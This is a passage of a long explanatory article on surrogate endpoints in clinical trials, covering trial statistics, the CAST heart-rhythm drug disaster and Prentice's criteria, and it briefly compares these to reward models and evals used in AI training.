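# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials as a precedent for training AI on fast proxies

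## What a surrogate endpoint is and why anyone uses one

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is a common example. Most people with high blood pressure feel nothing, and they take pills for it to lower their risk of a stroke years later. A trial that counts strokes needs thousands of people and several years, while a trial that measures blood pressure needs only a few dozen people and six weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists blood pressure in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* as an acceptable main measure for hypertension drugs, whatever the drug's mechanism.

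Surrogate endpoints are widely used. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate between 2010 and 2012. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) put the share of trials with a surrogate as their main measure at 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate.

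Definitions do vary, but the standard American ones come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary that the FDA keeps jointly with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The true outcome is the result people care about, which in medicine means how a person "feels, functions, or survives". A biomarker is a characteristic of the body that someone measures as a sign of health, disease or response to treatment: a cholesterol level, a heart tracing, the size of a tumour on a scan. A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate for short, is a measure that stands in for the true outcome when researchers judge a treatment, because they expect it to predict the benefit. Most surrogates in medicine are biomarkers. Most biomarkers are not surrogates, and a good deal of trouble has come from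 forgetting this. (Proxy is the looser word, for any measure that stands in for any goal.)

### Reading a trial result

Doctors trust blood pressure as a stand-in for stroke because many trials have measured both. In one, reported in *Prevention of stroke by antihypertensive drug treatment in older persons*, the SHEP Cooperative Research Group (1991) followed 4,736 people aged 60 and over whose systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) was at least 160. The group randomly assigned 2,365 of them to blood pressure drugs and 2,371 to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

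Each part of that design removes a rival explanation. If people chose for themselves, the healthier or more careful ones might take the drug more often, and would then have fewer strokes whether or not it worked. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in diet and temperament as well as age, so any later difference comes from the drug or from luck. The placebo gives both groups the same routine and expectations, and keeps a doctor's hopes from influencing the diagnosis. The average difference that remains between the groups is the treatment effect.

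Over five years, systolic pressure averaged 143 in the treated group and 155 in the placebo group, a treatment effect of 12 points on the surrogate. The true outcome was stroke, which 5.2 of every 100 treated people had, against 8.2 of every 100 on placebo. The ratio of these rates, the relative risk, is about 0.63 (the investigators' statistical model gave 0.64), so the drugs prevented a little over a third of strokes. In absolute terms, they prevented strokes in 30 of every 1,000 people treated. A patient deciding whether to take a daily pill needs that number too, because at the same relative risk, the drugs would prevent only a tenth as many strokes in people whose initial risk was a tenth as high.

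Many trials report a hazard ratio instead. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it, and the hazard ratio is the treated group's rate divided by the control group's. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 favours the treatment when the event is a bad one. The hazard ratio is close to the relative risk but not identical. In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) give a hypothetical example in which 5% of the remaining untreated breast cancer patients relapse or die each year, compared with 2.5% of the remaining treated patients. The hazard ratio is 0.5 throughout, but after five years the ratio of accumulated risks is about 0.53, because fewer people in the untreated group are still at risk. The two measures are nearly equal when events are rare.

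Luck affects any such estimate, and researchers express how much with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the treatment may have no effect. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled 48 trials with 344,716 participants. Among the nearly 187,000 with no earlier heart disease or stroke, each 5-point fall in systolic pressure went with a hazard ratio of 0.91 for major cardiovascular events, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.94. It took a group that large to get such a narrow interval.

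Across all participants, the same 5-point fall cut the risk of stroke by 13%, of heart disease from narrowed arteries by 8% and of death from cardiovascular disease by 5%. A measure is therefore a surrogate *for* a particular outcome, and a good surrogate for stroke may be a weaker one for death.

### The arithmetic of temptation

Suppose 3% of patients with some disease die each year, and a new drug would cut this to 2.25%. It prevents a quarter of deaths, so it is an excellent drug. How many patients does a trial need to show this effect?

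The answer depends on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. By convention they accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect where none exists, and they ask for 80% or 90% power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of the assumed size if it is real. Gan gives a standard formula for the number of patients, n, in each arm of the trial:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

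Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks of death in the two arms. The two z values come from the bell curve and depend on the error rates we accept. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists them in its tables as 1.960 for a 5% false alarm rate and 1.282 for 90% power. The square of their sum is 10.51. The term in square brackets is 0.0291 + 0.0220 = 0.0511, and the square of the difference in risk is 0.0075² = 0.00005625. The result is about 9,550 patients per arm, or 19,100 in all, each followed for a year.

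Now suppose that the researchers settle for a blood test, and that the drug shifts the average result by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely patients' values scatter around their average). For averages the formula is simpler:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. With d = 0.5 this is 2 × 10.51 ÷ 0.25 = 84.1, which rounds up to 85 patients per arm. The trial has shrunk by a factor of more than a hundred. Nor is half a standard deviation an exotic effect: in a blood pressure trial where readings scatter by 10 points, a figure Hickey and colleagues use, it means a fall of 5 points.

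Most of the gap arises because a death count provides little information about each patient. Of the 19,100 people in the large trial, about 500 will die within the year, and the comparison rests on how those 500 divide between the arms. For the other 18,600, the trial records only that they survived, which was likely anyway. A blood test gives a graded number for everyone. People also die of causes the drug does not affect, and DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, point out that this dilutes the effect a trial can expect to see. Because the effect is squared in the sample-size formula, halving it quadruples the number of patients needed.

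Following patients for longer reduces the number a trial needs. At the same yearly death rates, five years of follow-up would bring the requirement down to about 2,000 per arm, but the results would take five years. Hickey and colleagues describe a real trial comparing two ways of doing heart bypass surgery. Its designers calculated that they needed 1,464 patients per arm to detect a drop in ten-year mortality from 25% to 20%. The same article gives an invented example of a six-week trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure, which needs 33 patients per arm. That figure assumes 80% power, which is lower than in the bypass trial and slightly exaggerates the difference.

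Longer trials are also expensive. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) reports that an extra year of trial can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the patent runs down during the trial. It also cites an estimate that each year cut from the time a drug takes to reach the market raises research investment by 7% to 23%. This also affects patients, since companies tend to neglect diseases whose outcomes take longest to appear. Prevention is the extreme case, and experts convened by the Duke Clinical Research Institute in October 2025 concluded in *From Survival to Significance* that showing a benefit from a preventive treatment might take decades of follow-up. Without a surrogate, some treatments realistically would not be tested in a trial at all.

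However, the small trial can show little more than that the drug changes the blood test result. Among 85 treated patients, one would expect two or three deaths in a year, far too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths or causes them. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand has about an 8% chance of appearing even once. Manyara and colleagues count the risk of missing harms among the main objections to surrogates, alongside doubt about the benefit itself.

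### Predicting, monitoring and judging

One blood pressure reading can serve three purposes, and the evidence that justifies one of them does not justify the others.

A doctor may use a marker to predict strokes if people with higher readings go on to have more of them. Statisticians call this an individual-level association. The marker need not cause the strokes. Grey hair, for example, predicts death fairly well, although dyeing it does not help people live longer.

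Monitoring, by contrast, means measuring the same patient repeatedly to see whether the disease is advancing or the dose is high enough. The measurement has to track the patient's condition or her exposure to the drug, but the case for treating her at all usually rests on other evidence.

Blood pressure becomes a surrogate only when researchers use it to judge a treatment. They then need to know whether a treatment's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes, which neither of the other uses requires. The evidence for this is a trial-level association, a pattern across many trials in which the treatments that changed the marker more also helped patients more.

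It is easy to assume that a measure that predicts an outcome can also show whether a treatment works. Manyara and colleagues give the example of a set of drug trials whose main measure, agreed with the FDA, was a fall of at least 30% in parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium in the blood. The investigators cited observational studies in which patients with very high levels of the hormone died, broke bones and had heart trouble more often than patients with moderate levels. Those studies are evidence that the hormone predicts these outcomes, but they don't establish that lowering it with a drug prevents them. The investigators acknowledged that no published data documented a clinical benefit from a reduction of that size. Mike Lauer describes an earlier case in the NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). In the 1980s, doctors assumed that suppressing irregular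 heartbeats, a known warning sign after a heart attack, would help patients, until a placebo-controlled trial showed that those on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. The statistician Ross Prentice published the first influential definition of a valid surrogate in 1989, the year those results came out.

Blood pressure has the stronger kind of support. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which the reduction in strokes, heart failure and deaths was proportional to the fall in blood pressure, but the size of the benefit differed between drug classes. Manyara and colleagues would also want more evidence before assuming the relation holds for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidneys.

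### Fast signals in AI

People who build AI systems face a similar gap between what they can measure today and what they ultimately want. Training a model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, means making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and each adjustment requires a score, called the training signal, that separates better outputs from worse ones. For a chess program, the signal can be who won the game. No such result is available when a chatbot explains fractions to a child or advises someone about a lump, so developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's scores then serve as the training signal for the chatbot.

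Two other quick measures are used once there is a system to test. An eval is a test suite that scores the system's outputs before release, for example on exam questions or programming tasks. An A/B test is a randomised trial on the users of an online product. The company randomly assigns people to the old or new version, then compares clicks, ratings or return visits over days or weeks. A large company can easily find 9,550 users per arm, so the need for large samples, which pushes medicine towards surrogates, matters less here than the waiting time. If the true outcome for a tutoring system is what pupils still know after six months, and training takes a thousand successive adjustments, waiting for that outcome each time would take five hundred years, whereas a reward model returns a score in seconds or less.

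For an AI developer, a fast signal is closer to a necessity than a way to save time and money. It also shapes the product. A drug's molecule is already fixed by the time a surrogate is used to judge it, whereas a reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones, change the AI product itself. Medicine has spent some forty years, with considerable harm to patients, working out what evidence justifies concluding that a slow outcome has improved because a fast measure has. It is unclear how much of what medicine learned applies to AI products and the models inside them.

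## 1970s to 1992: the heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed a warning sign and raised deaths

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and for months afterwards survivors are at risk of sudden death, in which the heart's electrical rhythm breaks down and the heart stops pumping blood. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of an NIH registry entry, between 8% and 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack in the 1980s died within the next year, about half of them suddenly.

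Doctors thought extra heartbeats showed which heart attack survivors were in most danger. These beats, which many survivors have, start in the ventricles (the main pumping chambers) ahead of the normal beat. The patient may not feel them, but a portable recorder worn for a day will count them. Extra beats were associated with a fourfold higher death rate, according to *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman's inside account of the trial that eventually tested the idea.

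Researchers had considered that badly damaged hearts might produce both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case removing the beats would not prevent the deaths. But CDEK's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* reports that complex extra beats seemed to add to the risk of sudden death independently of how severe the damage was. The individual-level association was strong and had a plausible mechanism, since an extra beat at a bad moment might set off the fatal rhythm.

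The evidence on deaths was much less encouraging. Beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they also slow the heart and lower blood pressure, among other effects, so their effect on rhythm might not have been the reason. No trial of any other rhythm drug had found a significant benefit, and some had not found even a favourable trend. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 systematic review of these trials, which found no evidence that the drugs reduced death rates.

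Supporters of the hypothesis could explain these failures away. Most of the trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The drugs or doses may have been wrong, and side effects may have led patients to stop taking them. These criticisms were fair, but they meant that only a better trial could count against the hypothesis.

### Approval and prescribing

Encainide and flecainide looked like the better drugs because they suppressed extra beats very effectively and patients tolerated them well. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a dangerous sustained fast heart rhythm. Encainide reached the market in 1987.

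James Maloney, a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, wrote in a 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that the two drugs were labeled for immediately life-threatening rhythms. They were also labeled for milder disturbances that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk of making the rhythm worse. The labels did not include preventing sudden death in people who felt well, but the FDA does not regulate how doctors use a drug once it is on sale, and many doctors prescribed the two drugs for that purpose.

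The companies encouraged wide use. Maloney writes that advertisements in medical journals played down the risk of new rhythm disturbances. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the FDA told Bristol-Myers, the maker of encainide, in an October 1987 letter that its advertising still closely resembled a launch campaign agency staff had objected to. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

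Doctors knew that rhythm drugs could make a patient's rhythm worse. In the survey *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, 98% of the 65 specialists who answered had seen this happen. They considered it an occasional side effect that careful monitoring would catch.

Lauer recalls in his NIH article that many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because the drugs obviously worked. In their view, half the volunteers would go without treatment for a known danger. But they were assuming that the drugs prevented deaths, which nobody had shown for either drug and which the trial was meant to test.

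### The pilot study

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the part of the NIH that funds heart research, began with a pilot study in 1982. *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) summarises it. The investigators screened 4,000 people with recent heart attacks and enrolled 502, who took encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or a placebo for a year. A drug counted as effective in a patient if it removed more than 70% of the extra beats and more than 90% of the runs of several in a row.

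Flecainide met this standard in 83% of patients, moricizine in 66%, imipramine in 52% and the placebo in 37%. The number of extra beats varies a lot from day to day, so people who enter a study because of a high count tend to have a lower one next time, whatever they take. A doctor who prescribed a rhythm drug and then repeated the recording would often have seen an improvement that the drug had not caused.

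The pilot showed no sign that encainide and flecainide would raise deaths. Patients reported fewer adverse effects on these drugs than on the placebo. During the year, 19% of the placebo group had a serious event, such as heart failure or death, that a doctor could easily have blamed on a drug if the patient had been taking one.

With about 100 patients in each group, the study was far too small to compare death rates. The institute wanted to know whether a large trial was practical, and the pilot showed that it was. The investigators dropped imipramine, the least effective of the four drugs, and chose the other three for the large trial.

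### How CAST worked

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. It proceeded in four steps.

1. Clinics recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They needed at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms, and some loss of pumping strength. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* gives the limits for the last of these, in terms of the share of its blood that the left ventricle expels with each beat: below 55% in the first 90 days after the attack, and below 40% later on.

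2. Each patient then tried one or more of the three drugs, in random order, until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. There was no placebo at this stage. Anyone whose rhythm got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, left the trial.

3. The investigators randomly assigned each remaining patient either to the drug that had worked for that person or to a matching placebo.

4. They counted deaths. The main outcome was death from a rhythm disturbance, and death from any cause was a secondary one. The plan was to randomise 4,400 patients and follow them for three years, which would give 90% power to detect a 30% fall in sudden death.

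By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had started the second step. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug had suppressed the extra beats of 1,727 of them (75%), and only they went on to random assignment.

CAST is unusually informative about its surrogate because the surrogate had improved in every patient before the comparison began. When a drug fails in an ordinary trial, its defenders can argue that it didn't change the surrogate enough, or in enough people. Some of the improvement in CAST was surely day-to-day variation, given the pilot's placebo group, but that would only dilute a real benefit. The design also favoured the drugs, because patients who reacted badly to them in the first days were not included in the comparison of deaths.

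The statistical plan reflected the same optimism. The investigators proposed a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, with a 5% chance of a false positive. In March 1987, before enrolment began, the independent board set up to monitor the data cut the 5% to 2.5%, the standard a conventional two-sided test sets for showing benefit. This lowered the trial's power to about 85%. The board also added a boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths at which it would consider stopping the trial. DeMets and Friedman write that the board did not expect this boundary to matter.

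### Fifty-six deaths against twenty-two

The board first saw results in September 1988, when 1,147 patients had entered the randomised stage. To stay objective, its members saw the groups only under code names. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". The members did not know which was the placebo, so the treatment could have been preventing deaths. They decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number they expected by the end of the trial, were too few to act on, and they did not break the codes.

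The gap grew over the winter. In late January 1989 the trial's coordinating centre alerted the institute, and on 2 March the board held a conference call and learned which group was taking the drugs. The members asked for checks, including on whether anyone had mixed up the treatment codes and whether clinics had unreported deaths. The results held up, and in mid-April the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

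| Drug group against placebo group | Interim count, 1989 | Final count, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 against 725 | 755 against 743 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests | 33 against 9 | 43 against 16 |
| Total reported as deaths | 56 against 22 | 63 against 26 |

In the interim data, the relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The relative risk of arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5). There was about one extra death for every 22 people treated for an average of ten months.

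The final count is higher partly because it covers 43 more patients and includes reports that were still outstanding in April 1989. It also counts as deaths some people whose hearts stopped but whom doctors revived. A table that DeMets and Friedman adapted from the 1991 publication shows that the 63 and 26 include 7 such people on the drugs and 1 on placebo, so 56 and 25 actually died. The 56 may match the interim figure by coincidence, or because the two reports counted arrests differently; Pink Sheet's *LILLY DECABID AND KNOLL RYTHMOL USE SHOULD BE LIMITED TO LIFETHREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS* describes the interim 56 as "deaths or cardiac arrests".

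The complete data weakened the result slightly, lowering the ratio for arrhythmic deaths and arrests from 3.6 to about 2.6, as often happens when a trial stops on a striking result. Late reports would have made a bigger difference if the board had acted in September 1988, when the count of 3 against 19 crossed the boundary for harm. Once the clinics had sent in everything from that period, the count was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it.

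The companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs but contained no sign of a danger this serious, as Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*. This was probably because heart attack survivors often die anyway. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that about 10% of the treated patients in CAST died within a year, which would not have surprised a cardiologist of the time, since the usual range was 8% to 15%. But *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) puts one-year mortality in the placebo group at only 3.9%, which was surprisingly low, and without that comparison the treated patients' deaths would have looked like the ordinary course of the disease.

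The institute released the findings to the press within days, before most doctors had heard about them. Maloney reports that patients were frightened and their doctors were angry, but that officials believed informing doctors first through professional channels would have taken months, and that patients might have died in the meantime.

### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial. It suppressed extra beats less well, so fewer people had reached the randomised stage for it (272, including those given its placebo). In April 1989 their results slightly favoured the drug, but there had been very few deaths. The board also had reason to continue because moricizine works differently from the other two drugs.

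The investigators redesigned the study as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists the changes, most of which aimed to enrol patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. Recruits now had to be within 90 days of their heart attack and have weaker hearts, and doctors could use a higher dose. The most useful change was to randomise patients from the first day, so that half spent the two-week run-in on placebo. In the first trial, everyone took active drugs during the run-in, and the death rate had seemed higher than expected, but nobody could confirm this without a placebo group.

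By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine during the two-week run-in and 3 on placebo. The board let the trial continue for three more months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main trial would show a long-term benefit had fallen below 10%, so the board recommended stopping. The final count for the run-in was 17 to 3.

If encainide or flecainide also killed people in the first days of treatment, the first trial, CAST, could not have detected it, and its relative risk of 2.5 would understate the danger to someone starting either drug. This is a guess, because the three drugs differ and the harm from encainide and flecainide continued throughout the ten months.

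### How a drug can remove extra beats and still kill

Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical impulse that makes the heart contract. In healthy muscle, the impulse crosses the ventricles once and dies out because the cells behind it need a moment to recover before they can fire again. Muscle that is short of blood (ischaemic) already conducts slowly and unevenly. If a drug slows it further, an impulse may leave the damaged patch after the surrounding muscle has recovered and trigger that muscle again. When the impulse keeps circling, the ventricles quiver instead of pumping.

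Experiments in living hearts with old infarcts (areas of muscle killed by a heart attack) support this account. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) describes drug-induced changes in electrical conduction in tissue that remained short of blood, and a longer period in which the muscle is vulnerable to such a circuit.

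The trial's own data are consistent with this explanation. Events that looked like another shortage of blood to the heart were about equally common in the two groups, but many more were fatal among treated patients (55 against 17). The drugs seem to have turned survivable episodes into fatal ones. Some of the excess deaths also came from heart attacks in which the heart was too weak to maintain blood pressure, which fits the drugs' known effect of weakening the heartbeat.

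*Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* (Anderson, Platia and colleagues, 1994) compared patients by the type of heart attack they had had. For encainide and flecainide, the hazard ratio for death or cardiac arrest was 7.9 after a non-Q-wave infarction, which tends to leave living muscle with a precarious blood supply, and 1.8 after a Q-wave infarction. This supports the ischaemia explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study examined many characteristics and a few differences are likely to turn up by chance. Moricizine did more harm in patients taking diuretics, and the researchers suspected a different mechanism.

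The drugs did remove the extra beats from a treated patient's recording on an ordinary day, but the recording held no information about how the heart would behave the next time part of it ran short of blood. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets later included this kind of harm, which reaches the patient by a route that bypasses the surrogate, in their classification of the ways surrogates fail.

### How many people died outside the trial

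Nobody counted these deaths, and the estimates vary widely. In *Deadly Medicine*, the writer Thomas Moore blamed antiarrhythmic drugs for more than 50,000 deaths in the two years when CAST was enrolling (quoted in Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997, *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*). *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that, at the peak, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, more than the number of Americans killed in action during the whole Vietnam war.

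The simplest way to estimate the deaths is to apply CAST's excess death rate to everyone on the drugs. The trial found 4.6 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months, or about 5.6 a year. For 200,000 users, that is roughly 11,000 deaths a year, or 22,000 in two years. An estimate of 50,000 would require many more users, a higher excess death rate, or the inclusion of deaths from the older rhythm drugs that CAST did not test.

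Even the figure of 11,000 a year is based on the assumption that all the users resembled the patients in CAST, and not all of them did. Many took the drugs for disturbances in the heart's upper chambers, and some had never had a heart attack. Others had immediately life-threatening rhythms, which CAST did not study and for which the balance of risk was different.

Anderson and Pratt's group checked the estimates against national statistics. If the drugs had killed people on that scale, deaths from coronary artery disease should have risen above their trend as sales grew and dropped back when sales collapsed. The group fitted a straight line to the yearly death rate from 1982 to 1991 and found no such pattern. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after sales of the new drugs had dropped by 75%. According to the group,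 the data easily excluded an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

This is a serious objection to the largest figures, but it is incomplete. The group also found that total sales of the wider class of rhythm drugs fell slightly in the two years before CAST, so the new drugs were mostly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching patients between them would not raise deaths above the trend, because the trend would already include those deaths. An excess of 6,000 deaths in a country of about 245 million is also only two or three per 100,000, which is hard to detect when the rate was falling by about five per 100,000 each year. Several thousand deaths a year from encainide and flecainide would be hard to rule out, but a claim of tens of thousands would need better evidence than anyone has produced.

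### What CAST refuted

CAST refuted the claim that suppressing extra beats with these drugs would save heart attack survivors' lives. It also ended the use of suppression as a surrogate, because a measure that can improve in every patient while deaths more than double cannot show that a treatment works. Encainide and moricizine left the market. Flecainide is still sold, mainly for rhythm disturbances in the heart's upper chambers, with a prominent warning about its use in patients who have had a heart attack.

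CAST tested only what happens when a drug removes extra heartbeats, so it did not contradict the original finding that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats die more often.

The trial also didn't cover every drug or every kind of patient. It left out amiodarone, a rhythm drug that doctors then considered too toxic, according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The same review notes that only 19% of the patients had had their arteries widened and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so many probably still had heart muscle that was short of blood. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to people with other kinds of structural heart disease, such as thickened heart walls. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation because there was no direct evidence to support it. The criticism has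 some merit, but doctors also lacked evidence of harm in 1986, before the trial showed that the drugs it tested raised deaths.

Doctors had also been right that lethal rhythms were killing these patients. An implantable defibrillator stops a lethal rhythm with an electric shock after it begins, without suppressing the extra beats. Maloney praised the device's effect on survival in 1989, before large randomised trials had tested it, and those trials later confirmed the benefit. In one that ended in 2001, heart attack survivors with badly weakened hearts had 31% lower mortality if they received a defibrillator than if they had conventional treatment alone.

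## 1989 to 1998: criteria for judging a surrogate within one trial

CAST exposed a bad surrogate only by counting deaths. Statisticians wanted a rule for identifying a good surrogate from a trial that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. Ross Prentice, of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, finished revising the best-known attempt at such a rule in October 1988, six months before the CAST board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

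Most definitions at the time required little more than a close correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. Trials usually test the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. Under Prentice's definition, a measure is a surrogate if a test of "no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "no effect on the true outcome". A drug must then affect the true outcome if, and only if, it affects the surrogate. The definition does not specify how large the effect on the true outcome will be. Prentice thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

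Taken literally, the definition requires a long series of trials in which the two tests always agree, so Prentice proposed conditions that researchers could check in a single trial.

### The conditions, applied to an invented drug

Suppose 80% of untreated patients with a disease have a certain marker in their blood, and a new drug cuts that share to 20%. The risk of dying within a year is 5% for patients with the marker and 2.5% for patients without it.

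Let Z stand for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate (here the marker) and T for the true outcome (here death). The expression P(T | S) means the probability of the outcome given the surrogate. In the form that Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, gave them, the conditions are:

1. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
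2. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T). The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the risk is the same whichever treatment they received.

Prentice's version used hazards because he was thinking of trials that record when people die. His criteria were the last two on the list, plus a restriction to treatments whose effects on the surrogate do not cancel out. The last item on the list is the decisive one. Statisticians often call it the Prentice criterion, and it requires the outcome to be independent of treatment, given the surrogate.

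The invented drug shows how independence does its work. The death rate in each arm is an average of the two risks, weighted by how many patients have the marker:

untreated: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 2.5% = 4.5%

treated: 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 3.0%

Under independence, the 5% and the 2.5% are the same in both arms, so only the share of patients with the marker can make the death rates differ. The difference is a product:

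(5% − 2.5%) × (0.20 − 0.80) = −1.5 percentage points

If the drug did not change the marker, the second factor would be zero, and so would the effect on deaths. The effect would also be zero if the marker did not predict death, because the first factor would be zero and clearing the marker would not prevent deaths. For a yes-or-no marker, this completes the proof that a marker meeting the conditions also meets the definition.

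Now suppose the drug also damages the liver, which adds 4 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. Treated patients have a 9% risk with the marker and a 6.5% risk without it, so their death rate is 0.20 × 9% + 0.80 × 6.5% = 7.0%. The drug clears the marker from as many people as before, but the death rate rises from 4.5% to 7.0%.

The marker still predicts death in both arms, and patients who have it have a risk 2.5 percentage points higher than patients who don't. A doctor who followed only treated patients would see that those who lost the marker did better, and might well credit the drug. Independence fails because treated patients have a risk 4 percentage points higher than untreated patients with the same marker status, which nobody can see without comparing the arms.

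*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) graphs this situation with the surrogate on the horizontal axis, the true outcome on the vertical axis and one line for each arm. Independence means that the two lines coincide. In the example, the treated line is 4 points above the untreated one, which outweighs the benefit of fewer treated patients having the marker, so treatment leads to more deaths. The title refers to the extreme case in which every patient falls exactly on the line for their arm. Even then, a trial that measured only the surrogate could get the direction of the drug's effect wrong.

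### How much independence rules out

The liver damage is an obvious violation of independence, and it resembles what happened in CAST. Independence also fails if the drug helps patients in a way the marker doesn't capture. A drug that cleared the marker and separately prevented blood clots would save more lives than its effect on the marker would predict, so the marker would still fail the criterion.

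A measure can therefore qualify as a surrogate for one comparison of treatments but not for another. Prentice suggests that a series of blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, records of how much people smoke could help to judge an educational programme against lung cancer, but would be no use for judging a pill meant to prevent the disease in people who keep smoking.

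Independence can fail without any second route if the surrogate is too crude. One of Prentice's examples is the complete disappearance of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. Two treatments might make tumours disappear equally often while one of them shrinks the remaining tumours more. Patients whose tumours only shrank would then have different death rates in the two arms. Baker and Kramer make a similar point about bowel polyps, some of which can turn into cancer while others are harmless. Even if every bowel cancer began as a polyp, a drug that removed mainly harmless polyps would reduce the total number but leave a higher proportion of dangerous ones.

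Refining a surrogate does not always make it valid. Prentice describes a plan to judge breast cancer screening by the number of women diagnosed with advanced cancer, rather than waiting for deaths. For the substitution to be valid, women without an advanced diagnosis must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they were screened. This favours a broad definition of "advanced" that excludes only cancers with very little risk. Among women with an advanced diagnosis, the risk must also be the same whether or not they were screened, which favours a narrow definition. There may be no definition that meets both requirements.

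A patient's history can matter too. Prentice cites the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated men had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but did not have the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He thought lowering a risk factor might take years to have its full benefit, and might never make up for the damage already done. A man whose blood pressure has come down to 130 after twenty years at 160 may be in more danger than a man who was always at 130. If so, blood pressure fails the criterion even if the drug is safe.

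Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. He expected researchers to defend a surrogate on biological grounds as well as with trial data, because the data alone would rarely be enough to determine whether independence held.

### The proportion explained

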